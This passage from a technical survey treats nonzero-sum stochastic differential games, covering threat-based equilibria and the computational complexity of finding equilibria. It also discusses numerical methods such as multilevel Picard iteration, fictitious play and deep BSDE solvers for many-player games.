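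With nondegenerate noise, a rule is a best reply exactly when, in almost every state, it puts all its weight on actions that minimise the Hamiltonian. A mixture of two best replies is therefore a best reply, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The theorem also requires limits of best replies to be best replies to the limiting strategies. Noise is essential here too, because it gives the state a density. When the rules converge weakly, the densities converge strongly, so the products of rules and densities have the right limits. As in Mannucci's proof, the drift and the costs should be sums of one term per player.

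Hamadène and colleagues note that studies of infinite-horizon games have mostly used stationary relaxed strategies, separable actions, and discounted or long-run average costs. If a player's action set is convex and the action enters linearly, the average action can replace the randomisation. The intermediate actions in Mannucci's bang-bang games can be interpreted as such averages.

### Equilibria supported by threats

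The remaining approach lets players react to each other's past actions. Under a strategy with delay, a player's response at any time depends only on the opponent's control process up to a slightly earlier time. The delay ensures that two strategies together determine the actions. Without it, one player's strategy could be to match the other's current action while the other's is to do the opposite, and no pair of actions would satisfy both.

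A pair of costs (e_1, e_2) is an equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, there is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium in such strategies with expected costs within ε of (e_1, e_2). Buckdahn and colleagues characterised these payoffs for two-player games without running costs. *A BSDE approach to Nash equilibrium payoffs for stochastic differential games* (Lin, 2011) added running costs, including ones that depend on the expected remaining cost itself. *Nash equilibrium payoffs for stochastic differential games with jumps* (Lin, 2011) also allowed the two players' cost equations to be coupled.

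Let V^i(t,x) be the cost that the other player can force on player i when interested in nothing else. This is the value of a zero-sum game, which exists under Isaacs's original condition. The theorem states that (e_1, e_2) is an equilibrium payoff if and only if, for every ε > 0, there are control processes with expected costs within ε of it such that, at each time r and with probability at least 1 − ε,

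player i's expected remaining cost ≤ V^i(r, X_r) + ε, for i = 1, 2.

In other words, continuing is almost never worse for a player than being punished. The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, in which any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if every player prefers it to the worst the others can inflict.

In the construction, the players follow the agreed controls and check for deviations at times separated by at most δ. If player 1 deviates, player 2 switches at the next check to a strategy that forces a cost of almost V^1 on player 1. Before then, the deviation can shift the state by only about √δ. Since V^1 is Lipschitz in x, player 1 gains at most a constant times √δ, plus small errors. Conversely, if player i's remaining cost at some time were clearly above V^i with noticeable probability, player i could deviate then and secure V^i.

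At least one equilibrium payoff exists. If each player defends against the worst the other could do, each player i's remaining cost stays at or below V^i, up to small errors, so the condition holds. The noise may be degenerate, absent or controlled by the players. Lin assumes only that the coefficients are continuous and Lipschitz in x, the costs are bounded, and the action sets are compact.

The price of this generality is a large set of equilibria. Let two players choose a^i in [−1, 1], with

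dX^i_t = ( |a^i_t| − 2a^j_t ) dt + dW^i_t,

In a two-player example, T = 1, both players start at 0 and player i has cost E[X^i_T]. The construction still works even though these costs are unbounded. A positive action helps the other player, a negative one harms them, and both take effort. In one feedback equilibrium, both players choose action 0 and have cost 0. The worst punishment for player i is a^j = −1, which gives V^i(t,x) = x^i + 2(1 − t), so the punishment level at the start is 2. If both players always help, each has cost −1. If both always play −½, each has cost 1.5, which is still below the punishment level. Every common cost from −1 to 2 is an equilibrium payoff.

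The example also shows why these equilibria are only approximate. When both players are supposed to help until the end, a player who stops at time 1 − δ saves δ, and the other has no time to respond. Shortening the delay δ reduces this gain but never removes it.

Mutual help requires only the threat to stop helping, which is credible because doing nothing is itself a feedback equilibrium. The outcome with cost 1.5 depends on a less credible threat. The punisher must harm the deviator at a cost to itself of 1 per unit of time, and would rather do nothing once the deviation has happened. A Markov-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, but the definition of an equilibrium payoff does not.

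Another weakness is that the strategies take the opponent's actions as input, but a real player may see only the state, which makes deviations hard to detect. Over an interval of length 0.01, a change of 1 in the drift moves the state by 0.01, while the noise typically moves it by 0.1. With nondegenerate noise and bounded actions, Girsanov's theorem implies that a player can never prove from the state's path over a finite time that a deviation occurred.

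Rainer (2007), in *Two Different Approaches to Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games*, proves that the equilibrium notions based on BSDEs and on strategies with delay coincide when both equilibria exist. The result does not give a BSDE solution for every payoff that threats can support.

### The equilibrium each method reaches

| Method | Kind of equilibrium | Noise | Estimates on equations |
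|---|---|---|---|
| BSDEs with compact action sets (Hamadène and Mu) | Feedback rules, in the weak formulation | Nondegenerate | Density bounds for a linear equation |
| Quadratic BSDEs (Xing and Žitković) | Feedback rules, in the weak formulation | Nondegenerate | Hölder estimates for the system, by probabilistic means |
| Quadratic BSDEs (Jackson) | Bounded feedback rules, in the strong formulation | Nondegenerate | Hölder and gradient estimates for the system |
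| Relaxed strategies | Randomised feedback rules | Nondegenerate | Convergence of densities |
| Threats (Buckdahn and colleagues, Lin) | Epsilon-Nash equilibria with memory, for two players | Any, including controlled | None for the Nash system; only the values of zero-sum games |

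## Why computation grows exponentially with the number of players

Most existence theorems do not give a practical way to compute an equilibrium. A feedback equilibrium consists of N value functions, each depending on the positions of all the players, and even storing these functions soon becomes impractical as N grows. A better method might avoid storing them, but any algorithm has limits. The equilibrium condition creates a separate difficulty, even in games with two players and few states.

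### The number of grid points

The standard way to solve a partial differential equation numerically is to store the unknown function's values on a grid and replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring values. Suppose each player has a one-dimensional private state, the grid has 50 points per dimension, and each value takes 8 bytes.

| Players | Grid points | Memory for all N functions at one time |
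|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 40 kilobytes |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 12.5 gigabytes |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 7.8 exabytes (7.8 × 10^18 bytes) |

On a grid with 50 points per dimension, each additional player multiplies the number of points by 50, or by 50^d if each player's private state has d dimensions. With N players, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by about 2^(Nd).

Applications quickly reach high dimensions. *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games* (Hu and Laurière, 2023) describes a game in which the governors of New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania choose lockdown policies during an epidemic. Each region has four groups of people (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed), so the game's state has 12 dimensions. With all 50 US states and three groups in each, it has 150. *Deep Fictitious Play for Finding Markovian Nash Equilibrium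 in Multi-Agent Games* (Han and Hu, 2019) singles out games with 10 to 100 players, which are too large for conventional methods but too small to be approximated accurately by a game with infinitely many players.

If the players are identical, symmetry reduces the problem to one value function, which depends only on the player's own position and the number of opponents at each grid point. With ten players, the player's 50 positions and the C(58,9) ≈ 1.06 × 10^10 arrangements of the nine opponents give 5.3 × 10^11 points, or 4.3 terabytes. That fits on a few disks, but a solver still has to update every value at every time step. With 20 players, the count is 1.7 × 10^18. On a fixed grid of 50 positions, the count grows polynomially with N, but the polynomial has degree 49. For fixed N, symmetry reduces the number of points by at most a factor of (N − 1)!, however fine the grid.

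Some functions have descriptions much shorter than a table of their values. In a linear-quadratic game with ten players, for example, the 550 unknowns of the Riccati equations replace 9.8 × 10^17 grid values.

### The work at each grid point

In discrete-time games, averaging over the possible next states is a second source of exponential growth in computation. *Avoiding the curse of dimensionality in dynamic stochastic games* (Doraszelski and Judd, 2012) showed that continuous time can remove this second source. In its example, N firms compete with products of different quality. Investment can raise a firm's quality by one level, and random depreciation can lower it.

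In one period of the discrete-time game, each firm moves up, moves down or stays where it is. If each of N firms can independently end up in any of K states, there are K^N possible next states of the game, and each firm's expected value is a sum over all of them. For K = 3 and N = 14, this sum has about 4.8 million terms. In the continuous-time game, firms move at random moments. The probability that two firms move within the same interval of length h is of order h², so only single moves matter as h tends to zero. The sum then has (K − 1)N terms, which is 28 for the same K and N.

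With 14 firms and nine quality levels, one round of updating all the values took over 84 hours in discrete time and 2.93 seconds in continuous time. The continuous-time game needed more rounds because each update covers only the time until any firm's next move, which gets shorter as the number of firms grows. Even so, computing its equilibrium took about 20 minutes, while the discrete-time version would have taken more than a year.

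Even in continuous time, a game with fourteen firms and nine quality levels has 9^14, or about 2.3 × 10^13, combinations of qualities. Doraszelski and Judd solved this game by treating the firms as identical, which left 319,770 states. They also cut the number of quality levels from 18 to nine so that they could include more than eight firms.

The Nash system already has the advantage of continuous time. If the players have one-dimensional states and independent noise, the second-order part of each equation is a sum of N terms ∂_jj u^i. A difference formula for each term uses the two neighbouring grid points in direction j, so each point has 2N relevant neighbours, which equals (K − 1)N with K = 3. Common noise adds mixed derivatives, whose number grows like N². The work per grid point therefore grows moderately, and the exponential growth comes from the number of points. As Doraszelski and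 Judd note, the problem is equally severe for a single decision maker whose state has as many coordinates.

### Lower bounds for every algorithm

The curse of dimensionality concerns all algorithms, while the grid counts show only that one method requires a lot of computation. For a given class of problems and accuracy ε, an algorithm's worst-case work is the most work it needs for any problem in the class. The class suffers from the curse if, for some ε, the worst-case work of every algorithm grows exponentially with the dimension n. An algorithm overcomes the curse if its worst-case work is at most polynomial in n and 1/ε.

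Whether a class of problems suffers from the curse of dimensionality can depend on whether algorithms may use random numbers. Take a game in which actions have no effect, the state is a Brownian motion W in R^n started at 0, the horizon is T = 1, and a player has only a terminal cost g. The player's value at the start is E[g(W_1)]. Suppose g changes by at most the largest change in any coordinate, and an algorithm can access g only by evaluating it at points of its choice.

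If all these evaluations return 0, g could be the distance to the nearest evaluated point, measured by the largest coordinate difference, or minus that distance. The probability that W_1 lands within ½ of a given point is at most 0.4^n, because the probability for each coordinate is at most 0.4. After at most ½ · 2.5^n evaluations, W_1 is therefore more than ½ away from every evaluated point with probability at least ½, so the two possible values of E[g(W_1)] differ by at least ½. A deterministic algorithm gives the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least ¼ in one of them. For n = 100, such an algorithm needs more than 3 × 10^39 evaluations to guarantee an error below ¼.

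Random sampling avoids this problem. For such a function g, the variance of g(W_1) is at most 1 in every dimension, so the average over M independent samples has a standard error of at most 1/√M, or 0.2 with 25 samples. But the guarantee is weaker, because an unlucky sample can still give a large error.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved a lower bound for problems in which the decisions matter. A single controller acts in discrete time, with states in [0,1]^n, actions in [0,1]^m and a discount factor α < 1. The value function J solves

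J(x) = min_v { g(x,v) + α ∫ J(y) P(y|x,v) dy },

where g is the cost per period and P(y|x,v) is the probability density of the next state y. Both functions are bounded and Lipschitz. An algorithm can ask for their values at any points and must determine J everywhere to within ε. In the worst case, the number of questions is at least of order

(1/((1 − α)ε))^{2n+m}.

The exponent is 2n + m because P is a function of two states and an action. The proof starts from a problem in which the cost is the first coordinate of the state and the next state is uniformly distributed, whatever the controller does. Divide the set of all triples (y,x,v) into cubes of side δ, and suppose that an algorithm examines at most a quarter of them. Then for at least half of the cubes of states x, there is an action for which at least half of the cubes of next states y remain unexamined. Make P slightly larger on unexamined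 cubes where the next state has a low cost, and slightly smaller on those where it has a high cost. This change does not affect the values the algorithm examined, but a controller who uses these actions lowers the cost by order δ per period, or δ/(1 − α) in total. Accuracy ε therefore requires δ to be at most of order (1 − α)ε.

This bound assumes that the initial state's effect on the controlled process fades at a minimum rate. Without that assumption, (1 − α)² replaces 1 − α. In both cases, known grid methods need only this order of queries, so the bound cannot be improved. With ten state dimensions and one action dimension, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of queries by 2^21, or about two million. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a smaller exponent if g and P also have bounded higher derivatives.

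The theorem rules out a deterministic algorithm that needs a number of operations polynomial in both n and 1/ε. It does not by itself show exponential growth at a fixed ε, because the bound's constant factor depends on n and m. The exponent also does not carry over directly to differential games, where P is determined over short times by the drift and the volatility, which are functions of one state and the actions, not of two states. The proof concerns the value function, not the controller's actions. Chow and Tsitsiklis had claimed the same bound for finding a nearly optimal rule in their 1989 paper, but in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (2007) they acknowledged that their short argument was insufficient, although they still thought the claim was probably true.

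### Multilevel Picard methods

Random sampling also works for some nonlinear equations. Consider a single equation

∂_t u + ½Δu + F(∇u) = 0, u(T,x) = g(x).

By Itô's formula, its solution satisfies

u(t,x) = E[ g(x + W_T − W_t) + ∫_t^T F(∇u(r, x + W_r − W_t)) dr ].

The gradient has a similar formula, in which the factors (W_T − W_t)/(T − t) and (W_r − W_t)/(r − t) multiply the two terms. Both formulas contain the unknown gradient on the right-hand side. Picard iteration substitutes a guess for the gradient on the right, then repeats this with the result.

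Plain Monte Carlo sampling makes this very expensive, because each sample in one round requires new samples in the round before. With 1,000 samples per round, five rounds take 10^15 samples. Multilevel Picard methods reduce the work by writing the latest F(v_k), where v_k is the kth approximation of the gradient, as

F(v_0) + (F(v_1) − F(v_0)) + ... + (F(v_k) − F(v_{k−1})).

The early terms take little computation, so the method can use many samples for them. The later terms take more, but they are small if the iteration converges, so a few samples are enough. The method needs no grid and computes the value and the gradient at one chosen point.

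*Multi-level Picard approximations of high-dimensional semilinear parabolic differential equations* (Hutzenthaler and Kruse, 2017) proves that, under regularity assumptions on the solution, the computation needed to reach an error of ε is at most of order n ε^{−(4+δ)} for every δ > 0, so halving the error multiplies this bound by a little more than 16 in any dimension. *Multilevel Picard approximations overcome the curse of dimensionality* (2024) extends the polynomial bounds to errors measured by higher moments.

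Neufeld, Nguyen and Wu (2023), in *Multilevel Picard approximations overcome the curse of dimensionality in the numerical approximation*, allow the drift and volatility to depend on the state, and F to depend on t, x and u. They bound the amount of computation by a polynomial in n times ε^{−(4+δ)}. They assume nondegenerate noise with a lower bound independent of n, smooth coefficients whose first derivatives are bounded independently of n, and Lipschitz cost functions. They also require constants L_1, ..., L_n such that changing the jth component of the gradient by z changes F by at most L_j|z|, and L_1 + ... + L_n must stay bounded as n grows.

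The condition on the sum is restrictive. It holds for a controller who can push only one coordinate, with force at most 1, because F = −|∂_1 u| and the sum is 1. If the controller can push each coordinate with force at most 1, then F = −Σ_j |∂_j u| and the sum is n. The sum is also n if the whole force vector has length at most 1, which gives F = −|∇u|.

Hutzenthaler and Nguyen (2025), in *Full history recursive multilevel Picard approximations suffer from the curse of dimensionality*, showed that the method can fail without such a condition. In their example, a controller wants the first coordinate of an n-dimensional Brownian motion to end far from zero, but can push the motion only in the other directions, with a force vector of length at most 1. The force does not affect the first coordinate, so the value function u depends only on x_1 and t. The nonlinear term, the length of the vector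 (∂_2 u, ..., ∂_n u), is therefore zero for the true solution. But with k rounds, and sample sizes that also grow with k, the error of the multilevel Picard method grows faster than n^p for every p < k/2.

The error arises because the estimated derivatives are not exactly zero. If each of 10,000 derivatives has a sampling error of 0.1, the estimated vector has length about 10 instead of 0. The next round multiplies this error by another random vector whose length grows like √n. The example shows a weakness of the method rather than the difficulty of the problem, because the solution depends only on one coordinate and time.

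These theorems concern a single equation, so they do not cover the Nash system, which has N coupled equations. With quadratic effort costs, the products D_j u^j · D_j u^i are also not Lipschitz in the gradients. If the solution has bounded gradients, one can cut off the Hamiltonians at large gradients without changing the solution, but the bound may depend on N. The sum condition also fails because the coefficient of D_j u^i in player i's equation is player j's velocity, so if each player can move at speed 1, the Lipschitz constants add up to at least about N.

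The deterministic lower bound applies because the Nash system includes games in which no action has any effect. A deterministic algorithm that can only evaluate the costs at chosen points therefore cannot overcome the curse of dimensionality for all games with Lipschitz terminal costs. The multilevel Picard theorems do not settle whether a randomised algorithm can.

### Finding an equilibrium when there are few states

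If the state space is small enough to list, a natural method is to guess every player's strategy and values, then improve the guesses in turn. Doraszelski and Judd use this method but point out that it may not converge. When the strategies are fixed, each round brings a player's values closer to the correct ones by a guaranteed factor. This guarantee no longer holds once the strategies also change.

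Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any fast method works for all games. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its standard problem uses a directed graph in which each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. The graph may have 2^k nodes, too many to list, but a short program finds the neighbours of any node. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, since a finite path has two ends, but following the path can take about 2^k steps.

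A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists. NP-completeness is less suitable here because it concerns whether a solution exists, and finite games always have an equilibrium in randomised strategies.

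*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) reviews the results for finite games. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a static two-player game is PPAD-complete, although linear programming solves the zero-sum case efficiently. A discounted stochastic game has finitely many states, and the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A stationary strategy gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, so it is the discrete counterpart of a randomised feedback strategy that does not depend on time. A static game is a stochastic game with one state, so computing a stationary equilibrium is also PPAD-hard.

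The problem remains hard even if only one player acts in each state, which makes the choice there an ordinary maximisation. In a two-player example found by Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman, each player controls one state and has two actions there, and the only stationary equilibrium requires randomising. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that even approximating a stationary equilibrium to within some small constant is PPAD-hard for two players. Hansen and Nie showed that this holds for every error below about 0.0006 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They also proved that finding an exact equilibrium of these two-player games is in PPAD, and therefore PPAD-complete.

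Exact computation becomes even harder with more players. Hansen and Nie constructed three-player games with rational data whose only stationary equilibrium contains irrational probabilities. For four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots of integers with a given integer, a problem not even known to be in NP.

Computing an equilibrium can be hard even under a weaker definition of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly recommends actions to all the players, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Linear programming finds such equilibria of static games efficiently. But *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating a stationary one, in which recommendations depend only on the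 current state, is PPAD-complete for two-player stochastic games if the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. This is true even if one player controls all the transitions and each player has two actions. The problem becomes tractable if the recommendations may also depend on time, because one can then work backwards from a distant final period.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, consider players who learn separately, without communication or shared random numbers. They show that if PPAD-complete problems require nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time procedure of this kind can always reach a coarse correlated equilibrium to within an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. This assumption is stronger than assuming that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. They also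 give an algorithm whose error after M repetitions of a game with H periods is of order M^{−3/(3H+1)}. For H = 10, an error of 0.1 takes about 2 × 10^10 repetitions, ignoring constants. In a discounted game, the distant future matters little, so H need only grow like log(1/ε) for an error of ε. The running time is then quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

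All these results measure the running time against the size of the game, which includes the full list of states. If the states are the positions of ten players on a grid, the length of that list already grows exponentially with the number of players.

### From finite games to diffusions

The theorems above concern finite games in discrete time, but a simple construction extends the hardness of static games to stochastic differential games. Two players choose probability vectors a^1 and a^2 with k entries each, and their actions do not affect the state. Player i has running cost (a^1)ᵀC^i a^2, where C^i is a k × k matrix, and no terminal cost. With nondegenerate noise, the players' actions in a feedback equilibrium must form a Nash equilibrium of the static game with cost matrices C^1 and C^2 at almost every time and state. A fast algorithm for finding the equilibrium actions in all such differential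 games would therefore also solve every static two-player game quickly, so the problem is PPAD-hard. This difficulty grows with the number of actions k, not with the number of players or the dimension of the state.

In many differential games, each player's action affects only their own private state and running cost, so the static game splits into a separate minimisation for each player. With a final time T, one can then compute the values on a grid by working backwards from the terminal costs. At each step, the approximate gradients are known, so each player's minimisation can be solved, and the resulting actions give the values one step earlier. For these games, the grid method's computation grows exponentially only because the number of grid points does.

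If the game has no final time and the strategies depend only on the state, there is no last step to work backward from. The values and strategies at all states must be consistent with one another, as in the stochastic games where one player acts at a time. But the hardness proofs for those games connect states like the components of a circuit, with jumps between states that need not be close. A diffusion moves continuously through R^n, so these proofs do not apply to it directly.

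## Numerical methods for games with more players

### Grids for two or three players

With only a few players, one can solve the Nash system on a grid by working backwards from the terminal costs. Suppose each player has a private position on a line and noise of unit strength. Let Δ be the grid spacing, h the time step, v_j player j's velocity at the grid point x, and e_j the unit vector in direction j. Replacing the derivatives by differences gives

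u^i(t−h, x) = h f^i + (1 − Nh/Δ²) u^i(t,x) + (h/2Δ²) Σ_j [ (1 + v_jΔ) u^i(t, x+Δe_j) + (1 − v_jΔ) u^i(t, x−Δe_j) ].

If h ≤ Δ²/N and no speed exceeds 1/Δ, the coefficients of the values of u^i on the right-hand side are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they are the transition probabilities of a random walk on the grid. If each player also chooses v_i to minimise the right-hand side, the method computes an exact feedback equilibrium of a finite game in which positions jump between neighbouring grid points.

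With three players, 50 grid points per player, Δ = 0.1 and T = 1, the method needs 300 time steps and about 10^8 updates, which a laptop can do in seconds. With five players, it needs about 8 × 10^11 updates. *Convergence of Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games* (Han, Hu and Long, 2021) puts the practical limit of conventional methods at about five players.

### Fictitious play

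George Brown, another RAND researcher, proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way to find equilibria of static games. For a differential game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an initial feedback rule for every player.
2. For each player, hold the other players' rules fixed and solve the resulting control problem.
3. Replace every player's rule with the best response just found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rules stop changing.

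If the rules stop changing, each is a best response to the others, so they form an equilibrium. The N control problems in a round are independent, so N computers can solve them in parallel. Fictitious play therefore decouples the HJB equations, but each one still involves all the players' positions and so remains high-dimensional.

The two-player flocking game shows how this works. Let player i's rule be k(t)(x̄ − x^i). If both players use k_m in round m, the best response has coefficient k_{m+1}, where

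k_{m+1}′ = ½k_{m+1}² + k_m k_{m+1}, k_{m+1}(T) = λ/2.

If λ = T = 1 and the players initially do nothing, the coefficients at time 0 in the first four rounds are 0.4000, 0.2667, 0.2880 and 0.2855, compared with the equilibrium value of 0.2857. An error in the opponent's rule at one time affects a player's values only at earlier times, so the rounds in effect correct the rules backwards from the end of the game. As a result, the error shrinks by a larger factor in each round.

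Convergence can fail if a player's best action depends directly on what the other is doing at the same moment. Suppose the actions do not affect the state, and the running costs are

½(a^1)² + θ a^1 a^2 for player 1 and ½(a^2)² − θ a^1 a^2 for player 2.

The best responses are a^1 = −θa^2 and a^2 = θa^1, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Each round rotates the pair of actions by a quarter turn and multiplies its length by |θ|. For θ = 1, the players cycle through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) forever. For θ = 2, their actions double in size every round.

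The procedure above uses only the latest rules, whereas in Brown's original version each player responds to the average of the opponents' past play. With averaging, the example above converges: the average pair of actions tends to zero for every θ, and for θ = 1 its length after n rounds is about 1.9/n. Averaging does not guarantee convergence in every game. Hu (2019), in *Deep Fictitious Play for Stochastic Differential Games*, recalls that Julia Robinson proved convergence for zero-sum static games and Koichi Miyasawa for two players with two actions each, while Lloyd Shapley found a counterexample with three actions each. In Shapley's game, the players keep each choice for longer and longer before switching, so the averages never converge.

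Han and colleagues also consider a variant called policy update. Each round computes each player's expected cost when everyone follows the current rules, then uses the gradient of that cost to minimise the player's Hamiltonian. This replaces the search for a best response with a linear equation, which is easier to solve.

### Replacing the grid with simulated paths

The control problem in each round is still high-dimensional. The deep BSDE method, which Weinan E, Jiequn Han and Arnulf Jentzen introduced in 2017, solves it without a grid. It represents the value function by a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights, and adjusts the weights until the network fits the BSDE along simulated paths.

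Fix the other players' rules, and let H(t,x,p) be player i's Hamiltonian after minimising over i's own action. Let û(t,x) be the network's output. The method starts a path at a random state X_0, sets Y_0 = û(0, X_0), and repeats

X_{k+1} = X_k + s ΔW_k,

Y_{k+1} = Y_k − H(t_k, X_k, ∇û(t_k, X_k)) h + (sᵀ∇û(t_k, X_k)) · ΔW_k

until time T. Here ΔW_k is the change in W over one time step. If û were the true value function and the time steps were infinitely short, Y_T would equal the terminal cost g^i(X_T) on every path. Training therefore adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

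E| g^i(X_T) − Y_T |²,

which one estimates from a batch of simulated paths. The chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and each training step moves the weights a little way downhill.

The loss usually cannot reach zero with a finite number of time steps. In the earlier BSDE example with final value W_T² and no dt term, the exact solution has Z_t = 2W_t. Even with this Z and the right starting value, the final mismatch is T − Σ(ΔW_k)², so the loss is its mean square, 2Th. For T = 1 and 40 time steps, the loss is 0.05. A network with the right starting value but Z = 0 would have a loss of 2.

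A theorem by Han and Long, which Han and colleagues restate, justifies using the loss to measure error. If the coefficients are Lipschitz, the mean squared errors in Y and Z are at most a constant times the sum of the time step and the loss. The lowest achievable loss is also at most a constant times the sum of the time step and the best available network's error in representing the solution. These errors are averages over the simulated paths, so they are a poor guide to accuracy in states that the paths seldom visit.

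### Deep fictitious play

Hu combined fictitious play with neural networks to compute open-loop equilibria. Each player's network maps the initial states and the noise so far to that player's actions. The method needs no value function because it trains each network directly on the player's simulated cost. It holds the opponents' action processes fixed while training a player's network. Hu tested the method on linear-quadratic games with up to 24 players and proved that the underlying iteration converges for such games under conditions on the parameters. In the two-player flocking game, for example, a change in one player's average speed changes the other's best response by λT/(4+λT) times as much, so the error shrinks fivefold per round for λ = T = 1 but only by about 4% for λT = 100.

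Han and Hu used the deep BSDE method to compute feedback equilibria. Each player has a network for the value function, and the gradient of that function determines the player's rule. They used only the latest rules, because averaging would require storing every earlier network. In the open-loop case, one can average the actions along fixed noise paths without using more memory, and Hu found that averaging sped up convergence.

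Solving the control problems accurately in early rounds is also wasteful, because the opponents' rules are still far from equilibrium. Han and Hu therefore took only 100 training steps per player in each round. They found that using between 10 and 400 steps per round gave similar results if the total number of steps was the same.

Three of the test games have solutions computable from Riccati equations. The first is the interbank lending game of Carmona, Fouque and Sun, with common noise. In the second, each bank has a different aversion to risk. In the third, ten risk-averse players all control a shared ten-dimensional state. The times are for a single graphics processor.

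| Test game | Players | Error in values | Error in gradients | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interbank lending | 10 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 7 |
| Interbank lending with risk aversion | 10 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 13 |
| Shared state with risk aversion | 10 | 6.5% | 0.4% | 20.5 |

These are relative squared errors, meaning the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the true values from their average. Taking square roots shows that in the first game, a typical error is about 21% of the standard deviation for the values and about 4.5% for the gradients. The gradients matter more because they determine the actions. The errors changed little when Han and Hu doubled the duration of this game or tripled the strength of the lending between banks.

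They also solved the interbank game with 50 banks. The banks are identical, so one network is enough, and swapping two of its inputs gives another bank's rule. Even so, training took 35 hours. The distributions of final reserves and actions closely matched the exact ones.

Finally, Han and Hu replaced the linear lending term with 10(X̄ − X^i)³, which gives a type of game that Carmona and colleagues had called hopeless to solve exactly. The final reserves had a kurtosis of 2.72, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, which means fewer extreme values. Han and Hu had expected this because the cubic term pulls distant banks back strongly. This agreement makes the computed solution more plausible, but it does not measure how much a bank could gain by deviating.

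### What the convergence theorem assumes

Han and colleagues proved that deep fictitious play converges if the drift has the form b = sφ with φ bounded, and some further conditions hold. They assumed that the coefficients and costs are Lipschitz in the state and the actions. They also assumed that the gradients of the equilibrium value functions, multiplied by sᵀ, are bounded, which is true if the game is short enough, or if the costs are bounded and the noise is nondegenerate. Finally, they assumed that, for given gradients, a change in everyone's actions changes the best responses by at most √κ times as much, with κ < 1.

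Suppose each round solves the control problems exactly. Then for every small ε > 0, the mean squared error after m rounds is at most

C (κ + ε)^m

times the initial squared error, where C depends on ε but not on m. In the example with rotating actions, κ = θ². If the actions are confined to bounded intervals, the theorem covers every |θ| < 1, and the cycle at θ = 1 shows that the condition κ < 1 cannot simply be dropped. In games where the static game splits into separate minimisations, one can choose κ as small as one likes. The error then shrinks faster than any geometric sequence, as in the flocking calculation.

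With approximate solutions, the bound gains a term proportional to the time step and a weighted sum of the losses from every round. The loss from round j has weight (κ + ε)^{m−j}, so inaccuracies in early rounds have little effect by the end. This supports Han and Hu's choice of short early rounds. The result also requires that the equilibrium rules be Lipschitz in the state and that each round end with a projection that keeps the computed rules similarly regular.

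If the losses are small enough, the computed rules form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. But the theorem assumes small losses and does not show that training achieves them. Han and colleagues say it is still open whether networks of moderate size can represent the required functions in high dimensions, and whether training finds weights close to the best ones. They suggest using the training loss, which can be observed, in place of the assumption.

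The constant in the error estimate can also be very large. This version simulates paths without drift so that the same simulation can be used for all players and rounds, but the equilibrium paths do have drift. Part of the proof uses Girsanov weights to transfer the error estimate between the two sets of paths. If ten players each have drift of size 1 for one unit of time, with independent unit noise, the mean square of the weight is e^10, or about 22,000.

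They again tested the method on the ten-bank lending game, this time with policy update, and the relative squared error in the gradients was 0.27%. As they point out, the theorem does not cover this test, because the costs are not Lipschitz, φ is unbounded and the game is not short. They also left out the projection. The method can therefore be accurate even when the theorem's assumptions fail, at least in a game with quadratic value functions.

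### Networks that follow the pattern of interaction

In many games, each player interacts directly with only a few others, called its neighbours. *Finite-Agent Stochastic Differential Games on Large Graphs* (Hu, Long and Zhou, 2026) builds this structure into the neural network. In the simplest version, each layer contains one number per player. A player's number in the next layer depends only on the current numbers of that player and its neighbours, because the weights between all other pairs are fixed at zero throughout training.

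This saves many weights when the graph is sparse. For 100 players in a ring, a fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,100 weights. The graph-based layer has at most 600M, where M is the number of parallel channels that carry information between players. Hu and colleagues approximate the ratio of the second count to the first by M times the fraction of possible edges that are present, which is 2% here for M = 1. The actual bound is about 6%, because the approximation leaves out the weights that each player needs regardless of the number of edges.

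Information travels only one edge per layer, so a player's rule can depend on the opposite side of this ring only if the network has about 50 layers. A theorem for static games suggests that far fewer may be enough. Suppose a change in the players' actions changes the best responses by at most ρ < 1 times as much, measured by the largest change for any player. Then a suitable network with K + 1 layers approximates the equilibrium actions with error at most

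δ/(1 − ρ) + ρ^{K−1} A,

where A is the size of the largest equilibrium action and δ is the error in approximating a single best response. The second term is the error one would have after K − 1 rounds of best responses, starting from zero, and each layer can carry out one such round. For ρ = ½ and K = 8, it is less than 1% of A.

In Lacker and Soret's flocking game on a network, players a few steps away also have little influence, because each additional step multiplies the influence by f/(1+f), which is less than ½ when λ = T = 1.

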